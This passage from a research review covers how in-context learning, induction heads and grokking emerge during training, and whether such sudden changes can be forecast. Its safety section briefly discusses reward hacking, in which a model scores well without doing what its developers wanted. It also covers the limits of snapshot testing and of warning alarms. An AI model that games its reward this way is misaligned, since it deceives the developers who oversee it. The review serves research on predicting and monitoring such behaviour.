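The later skills reuse some earlier parts. Before the network could copy answers, it had learned to favour both letters in the question. When one letter leaves the other unchanged, this gives the right answer half the time. The network later learned to suppress the letter that has no effect. The head that copies answers is also mainly responsible for this suppression.

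Todd and colleagues also report an abrupt rise in accuracy on questions whose answers the network could not copy. This seems to conflict with their description of the later skills as developing gradually. Part of the explanation may be that these questions draw on several skills. Recognising elements like d solves about 29 percent of them, and elimination solves another 39 percent. If both skills improve together, the combined accuracy can climb quickly. "Abrupt" and "gradual" are also relative terms, and the researchers do not measure how long each rise lasts compared with the training before it.

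### Answers from the context or from memory

A model can often answer either from its prompt or from what it has stored in its weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which training data favour each strategy. Their transformers received eight labelled handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise it. In many sequences, the ninth character also appeared among the first eight, so the model could instead copy its label from the prompt.

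In-context learning became stronger when characters appeared in clusters, when there were more distinct characters, when a character could have several labels, and when the images of each character varied more. These changes make the context more useful or make memorising harder. Ordinary text has similar properties. For example, a rare surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of articles.

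Networks usually gained one strategy at the expense of the other. The two coexisted when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies falling roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is close to the pattern for words in many languages. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, did not learn in context from the same data.

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reports training similar networks for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning rose and then slowly faded, even though copying from the context could solve every training sequence. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a researcher who watched only the loss would have missed the change. Making the networks deeper did not clearly help, but training them on a larger number of different characters slowed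 the decline.

The paper describes this as the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. Penalising large weights, which often helps networks grok, also kept in-context learning from fading throughout the runs, unless the penalty was too strong. This suggests that the in-context solution needs smaller weights, much as Varma and colleagues argue that the general solution does in grokking.

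Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the network ends up using memory to choose among the labels in the context. Suppose that in training character X always had label 24 and Y always had 25. In a test, they swapped the labels in the context, so that X went with 25 and Y with 24, then asked for the label of X. Early in training the network answered 25, following the context. Later it answered 24, the label it had memorized. But when 24 did not appear in the context, the later network did little better than guessing.

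This hybrid strategy uses nearly the same second-layer heads as in-context learning, but the first-layer heads change. At first, they attend from each label to the character before it, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later, they attend from each label to itself, and the second layer finds the label that X had in training. An induction head can therefore remain in a network that no longer learns from its context.

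The hybrid strategy also helps in-context learning to form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. But in-context learning never appeared if the whole hybrid strategy had formed first. In-context learning needs part of this competing strategy to be in place, but the strategy must develop slowly enough for in-context learning to appear before it is complete.

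In-context learning persisted in both two-layer and 12-layer networks when the context contained the exact image used in the question, rather than another drawing of the same character. Whether in-context learning fades in large language models is unknown, since neither study trained one. Language contains so many rare words that any decline could take a very long time.

### How many tasks are enough

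Instead of learning from context, a model can memorise individual labels or whole tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers prompts with up to 16 examples of a noisy linear relation between eight inputs and an output. They varied only the number of different relations used in training.

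An ideal memoriser compares the examples with every relation it knows. It gives each one a weight proportional to

e^(−(sum of squared errors) / (2σ²)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 here, and then averages the relations. A general learner instead uses ridge regression, which works for any relation. In a version with one input, suppose the memoriser knows only the slopes 1 and 4, the true slope is 2, and every example has input 1 and output 2:

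| Number of examples | Memoriser's slope | General learner's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

More examples make the memoriser more certain of the wrong answer, while the general learner approaches the right one.

The transformers behaved like the memoriser when they had few training relations. With many, they behaved like the general learner, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. For a fixed number of training sequences, the shift was smooth as the number of relations grew. More training moved networks towards memorising if they had fewer than about 16,000 to 33,000 relations, and towards the general solution if they had more. The boundary should therefore sharpen as training data grows, and Raventós and colleagues infer a true phase transition in the limit of infinite data. That transition would occur as the number of relations increases,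 not over the course of training.

Below the threshold, smaller networks first approached the general solution and then moved away from it, a pattern similar to the fading of in-context learning. In most of these runs, quadrupling the number of relations roughly doubled the time before the network started moving away.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both patterns as a trade of fit against complexity. Memorising fits the training tasks better but requires storing all of them. In their model, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising after N training steps is

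γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (complexity cost of memorising).

The researchers estimate the complexity cost by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs, and they fit three numbers to the networks' behaviour: γ, α and an exponent in the cost. For illustration, take γ = 1, α = 0.5, a loss advantage of 0.1 and a complexity cost of 50:

| Training steps | Log-odds | Weight on memorising |
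|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | −10 | under 0.01% |
| 221,000 | −3 | 5% |
| 250,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 281,000 | 3 | 95% |

The evidence for memorising accumulates gradually and at a slowing rate, but most of the switch to memorising takes only 60,000 steps. Doubling the complexity penalty would delay the midpoint of the switch to step 1,000,000. Training on more tasks raises the penalty for memorising and shrinks its loss advantage, so the general solution lasts longer.

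The formula closely matched the behaviour of transformers on three kinds of task, including linear regression. It also led Wurgaft and colleagues to dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only strengthens the general solution. Their networks trained to estimate the mix of balls in an urn drifted slowly towards memorising, even with many training tasks. If regression networks do the same, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported partly reflects when they stopped training, although their longest runs, at 2 million steps, showed no such drift.

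The tradeoff between fit and complexity explains why a network uses one of two available strategies rather than the other. It does not cover the earliest part of training, so it cannot explain why the induction circuit forms abruptly. This explanation also assumes that the strategies only compete, but Singh and colleagues found that one can help the other form.

### Separate dates for separate abilities

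"In-context learning emerges suddenly" is true of some of these abilities and unsupported for others:

| Ability | Is its arrival abrupt? | Does it stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting late tokens better than early ones | Yes, early in language model training | The score stays level in the models of Olsson and colleagues |
| Few-shot accuracy averaged over language tasks | Mostly gradual after an early start | Yes in Pythia, but the heads behind it change |
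| Starting an answer when only the examples show the task | Yes in the toy task, probably in OLMo-2 | No sign of fading in the runs studied |
| Working out answers that the context does not contain | Gradual for single skills, faster for their combined accuracy | No sign of fading in the algebra networks |
| Following the context over memory | Often fast in small networks | It can fade gradually |

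Testing these distinctions on a large model would require its developer to publish closely spaced snapshots from the first few thousand steps and regular ones through the rest of training. At each snapshot, researchers could measure the probability of the correct first token relative to the alternatives, separately from later tokens, using both informative and arbitrary labels. If this relative probability rose steadily before step 50,000 in a run like OLMo-2's, the apparent jump would come from the scoring. If it stayed flat and then rose, the model would have learned to identify the task within a short period.

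Removing induction heads and function vector heads at every snapshot would show when few-shot learning shifts from relying on one to relying on the other. Researchers could test whether in-context learning fades by using prompts whose examples contradict what the model has memorised, such as examples that swap the capitals of France and Italy. If the model followed these examples less and less while its loss kept falling, memory would be displacing in-context learning, as it did in the small networks.

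## Can the moment of change be predicted?

Some sharp changes can be predicted. Induction heads form within a short stretch of training, and researchers can estimate when from two settings that developers choose before training starts. Forecasts for grokking are rougher, and there is hardly any evidence that forecasting works for abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

### Why surprise matters for safety

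Olsson and colleagues worry that harmful behaviour could appear as abruptly as multi-digit addition has in some models. Their example is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Developers usually check for harmful behaviour by testing snapshots of a model during training. Barez and colleagues point out that if an ability can appear after a little more training, a harmless snapshot gives only limited assurance that the finished model will be harmless. Tests on smaller models have the same weakness if abilities can appear with a small increase in size.

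Researchers who attribute jumps to coarse metrics are more optimistic about prediction, because a continuous score should rise before the ability becomes obvious. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that many people took the original work on emergent abilities as evidence that forecasting was impossible. The best way to settle this is to make forecasts and check them against the results.

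### A timing law for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning rise at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the timing depends on how the model is trained. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found this in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, while studying how well language models predict human reading times. The models predict reading times best early in training, and earlier work had placed this peak at about 2 billion tokens. The peak mostly coincided with the appearance of specialised attention heads, which formed at about 2 billion tokens in Pythia models but at about 64 million in small GPT-2 models.

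In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider turned this observation into a formula. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights, varying the batch size B (the number of texts per update) and the context length C (the number of tokens in each text). They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They dated the induction heads to the point where the best prefix matching score starts to climb. Across 35 models, the number of tokens read by then was approximately

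N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000.

For a small training run and for the settings used in Pythia, the formula gives:

| | Small run | Pythia settings |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size B | 16 | 1,024 |
| Context length C | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| B^0.63 × C^0.38 | 5.7 × 13.9 | 78.8 × 18.1 |
| Tokens before induction heads form | 46 million | 820 million |
| Updates before induction heads form | 2,800 | 390 |

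With the Pythia settings, each update covers 128 times as much text, but the number of updates needed to form the heads falls only by a factor of seven. The model therefore processes 18 times as much text before they form.

Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed. If this holds for larger models, a developer could find out when they will form in a large model by first training a small one with the same batch size and context length.

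The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B × C, which the researchers already know. Predicting the number of updates is a harder test. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and applied it to the other seven, repeating this for five different groups of seven. The formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation in updates.

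The formula is less accurate for Pythia. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured five sets of Pythia snapshots and found almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens. By the next snapshot, at 2.1 billion, induction heads had formed. The formula's prediction of 820 million tokens is therefore at least 250 million too early. All the Pythia models share one batch size and context length, so they test the formula at only one point. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which affected the timing in Howe's own experiments.

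### Repeated pairs and late accuracy

Whether induction heads form at all depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled two properties of repeated word pairs. Suppose "Dr" was followed by "Ferreira" earlier in a text. Frequency is how often a token like "Dr" comes up again, as a share of all tokens. Reliability is how often "Ferreira" then follows it again. Across 60 models, the boundary between forming strong induction heads and not forming them was roughly

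reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

If 10 percent of tokens are such repeats, the same token must follow about 37 percent of the time, rising to about 89 percent if only 1 percent are. This reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10 percent and a reliability of 90 percent, but not with a frequency of 90 percent and a reliability of 10 percent, although 9 percent of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

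In natural text, reducing the share of passages with repeated pairs made the rise less steep but did not significantly change when it began. Repetition was also not always enough to produce induction heads. None were detected by the prefix matching score in artificial languages where each token was independent of the one before it, even with frequency and reliability both at 90 percent.

The researchers also compared four measures of the change in one model: the prefix matching score, the amount by which the head raises the correct token's score, the correct token's average rank among all 50,257 tokens, and accuracy. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, though accuracy, which counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first, changed slightly later.

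The lag can be longer than it was in that model's plot. The researchers fitted the timing formula separately to each measure. For the small run in the table above, the fitted formulas predict that accuracy rises about three times as late as prefix matching. With the Pythia settings, accuracy rises only about 10 percent later. A forecaster who uses a coarse metric can therefore lose much of the warning time, although the change is abrupt on all four measures.

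### How long grokking takes

For grokking, the nearest equivalent is a formula that Kataria fitted to a survey of 384 small networks:

time to generalise ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × (weight decay)^−0.64.

Here "data" is the share of the table used for training. Halving that share multiplies the time by 2^2.04, or about 4.1, so a network that needed 10,000 steps would need about 41,000. Halving weight decay multiplies the time by about 1.6, and halving the width by only 1.2.

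The formula explains 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time, or 82 percent if it includes interactions between the settings. Kataria fitted it only to the 297 runs that generalised, so it can estimate how long a network will take if it generalises, but not whether it will.

Theory predicts a stronger effect of weight decay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, so halving either would double it. Kataria's survey stopped runs at 150,000 steps, which may explain part of the difference. The fit left out the slowest networks, many of which had weak weight decay, so it understates how much weak weight decay delays grokking.

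The exponent for data does not hold everywhere either. By this formula, cutting the training share from 30 to 25 percent would make training take about 1.45 times as long, but the same cut made Power and colleagues' S5 networks take about six times as long.

Ootani tested predictions fixed before training, including one about the highest accuracy a network could reach. If no training equation has 7 as its first number, for instance, the network cannot learn what 7 means in that position. With one, two or three numbers withheld in this way, the predicted maximum accuracy on the 30 test equations was 71, 43 or 14 percent, respectively. No run significantly exceeded its limit at any of the three network sizes.

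Ootani also predicted that networks would generalise later when symbols' meanings differed more between the first and second positions. The rank correlation between this difference and the time to generalise was at least 0.75 at every size, where 1 would mean identical ordering. A third prediction, that a middle level of weight decay would work best, failed. It was based on an earlier set of training runs, whereas the successful predictions used only the structure of the task.

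### Differences between runs

Formulas based on settings predict the same moment of change for every run with those settings. This is a reasonable approximation for induction heads. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six set-ups with three seeds each, the heads formed at similar times. In 30 otherwise identical runs by Howe, the heads took only 1.3 times as long to form in the slowest run as in the fastest.

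The timing of other abilities varies more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compared ten seeds of Pythia at each of several sizes. The same ability could appear at quite different points in training, though larger models acquired abilities earlier on average. On a simple repetition task, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. Researchers need a signal from inside a particular run to predict when an ability will appear in it.

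### Early warnings of grokking

A useful warning must come early, avoid false alarms, and work without knowledge of the finished network. The last condition rules out restricted loss in its original form. Two recent signals of grokking meet that condition but have problems with the other two.

Xu's commutator defect measures how much the order of two training batches matters. The defect counts as a warning once it exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum of 20. Xu took this rule from earlier work on modular arithmetic. On the command and bracket tasks, the warning came with 17 to 98 percent of the time to generalisation remaining.

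Such a wide range makes it hard to predict from an alarm when a run will generalise. On the command task, two runs with the same learning rate triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. On the bracket task, among runs with the same learning rate, the one with the earliest alarm, at step 1,000, was the last to generalise.

Xu reports that the lead time closely follows a power law in the time to generalisation (R² = 0.99 on commands). This is less useful than it sounds, because the two quantities are nearly equal. The lead time is the time to generalisation minus the time of the alarm, and the alarm usually came early. To use the formula, a forecaster would also need to know already when the network will generalise.

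The alarm rule could also raise false alarms. In modular arithmetic runs that did not grok, the curvature that the defect measures still grew 30- to 50-fold, more than enough to meet the first half of the rule. Xu also found that the weights' movement became less concentrated in a single direction before generalisation on the bracket task, but only after generalisation on the command task.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms. They tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples. For each short window of training, they fitted a linear rule to how the distribution of these probabilities changed from step to step, and measured the rule's error. The alarm went off when this error exceeded ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. They chose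 these thresholds by rule of thumb, without tuning them to the results.

On fresh seeds, the alarm came before generalisation in four of the five runs that grokked, with a median warning time of 1,068 steps (95 percent interval 142 to 2,426). It also went off in six of the 12 runs that did not grok, so most of the alarms were false. A looser threshold caught all five runs that grokked but gave false alarms in 11 of the other 12. On a different set of seeds, the original rule produced almost no alarms.

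### Early warnings of induction heads

The most careful forecasts so far are for induction heads, where researchers know which part of the circuit to look for. Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language and used a previous-token score of 0.10 in a first-layer head as the warning. Copying improved sharply a median of 975 steps after the warning, or about 15 percent of the time from the start of training to the improvement.

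The alarm also predicted which runs would change early or late, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Howe compared it with the best threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight. This threshold ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the change was practically under way. A high correlation alone is therefore poor evidence of a good forecast.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained networks that could not develop the ability because their text contained no repetition or they had only one layer. None of these 15 runs set off the alarm. Howe then finalized the rule and published it before training new networks. The 300-step forecast interval contained the actual change in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language.

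Howe also designed a language to defeat the rule. In this language, knowing the previous token helped to predict the next one even without any repetition. Previous-token heads therefore formed in all ten networks that could not develop induction, and all ten gave false alarms. When Howe also required early signs of copying, the rule gave no false alarms in those ten networks, and in the others it gave the alarm a median of 1,900 steps before the change.

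Ordinary text is probably closer to this second language. In the Pythia snapshots at 1.07 billion tokens, previous-token heads had already formed while induction was still almost absent. Howe found the same order in two other families of open language models. These findings support the idea that the circuit's first part develops early in real language models, and they mean that its appearance alone does not show that induction heads are about to form.

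Changing the learning rate or the batch size broke the fixed 975-step forecast. The alarm still came after a similar share of the wait, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional rule:

step of the change ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm.

An alarm at step 5,000 would predict a change at about step 5,950, with an allowed range of 5,550 to 6,800. In all five runs at a new learning rate, the change fell within the range this rule predicted, but the range is wide. Its upper end is 1.23 times its lower end, while the slowest of the original 30 runs took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. The five results were much closer to the central estimate than the range required, so the rule may be more precise than this test could establish.

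The signals compare as follows:

| Signal | Change | Warning | False alarms | Alarm rule set in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of batch order (Xu) | Grokking | 17 to 98 percent of the time to generalisation | Measure also grew in runs that did not grok | Carried over from earlier work |
| Misfit of a linear rule (Wang, Ying and Kanamori) | Grokking | Median 1,068 steps | 6 of 12 | Yes |
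| Previous-token head (Howe) | Induction | Median 975 steps | 0 of 15, but 10 of 10 in the second language | Yes |
| Previous-token head plus early copying (Howe) | Induction | Median 1,900 steps in the second language | 0 of 10 in the second language | Yes |

### Changes nobody has named

In all these forecasts, the researchers already knew which change to look for. Howe, for example, knew that induction would emerge, which head would form first, and how to measure success. The safety concern is mainly about abilities for which developers have none of this information.

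*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that loss thresholds could help turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". If a type of ability tends to appear at a certain loss, developers could prepare before a model reaches that loss. But researchers can locate a threshold only for an ability they have already tested in other models, so thresholds would be much less useful for dangerous skills that nobody has identified.

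The forecasts of harmful behaviour that Barez and colleagues review also start from a target chosen in advance. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the likelihood of rare harmful answers across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted future reward hacking from measurements taken during training. Their method had an 82 percent chance of ranking a case that led to reward hacking as riskier than one that did not.

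Detecting a change that researchers haven't identified in advance requires a signal that doesn't depend on a particular task. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how flat the loss is around the current weights. It changes at about the same time as several known developments inside transformers, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched the two only after training, as with most progress measures.

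Howe tested a more general warning signal for grokking, a spectral measure that needed no labels. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test with criteria set in advance, it gave false alarms on new runs that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method rather than approaching generalisation. One failed measure in small networks does not prove that general warnings are impossible, but it is a good reason to distrust one that has been checked only in hindsight.

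The problem is harder for large models because a developer usually trains a frontier model only once, and so has no matching runs in which the ability never appeared. Without such runs, nobody can measure the rate of false alarms. Howe suggests building a collection of models prevented from learning particular abilities, either by removing the relevant training data or by changing the architecture.

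Researchers could use such a collection to test general alarms fairly. One team would publish an alarm rule and apply it without knowing which abilities the models could develop. A second team would test every snapshot on a wide range of tasks and record each sudden change. Comparing the two records would show how many changes the alarm missed and how many false alarms it raised. Even a successful alarm would indicate only that something was about to change, and developers would still have to find out what the change was.
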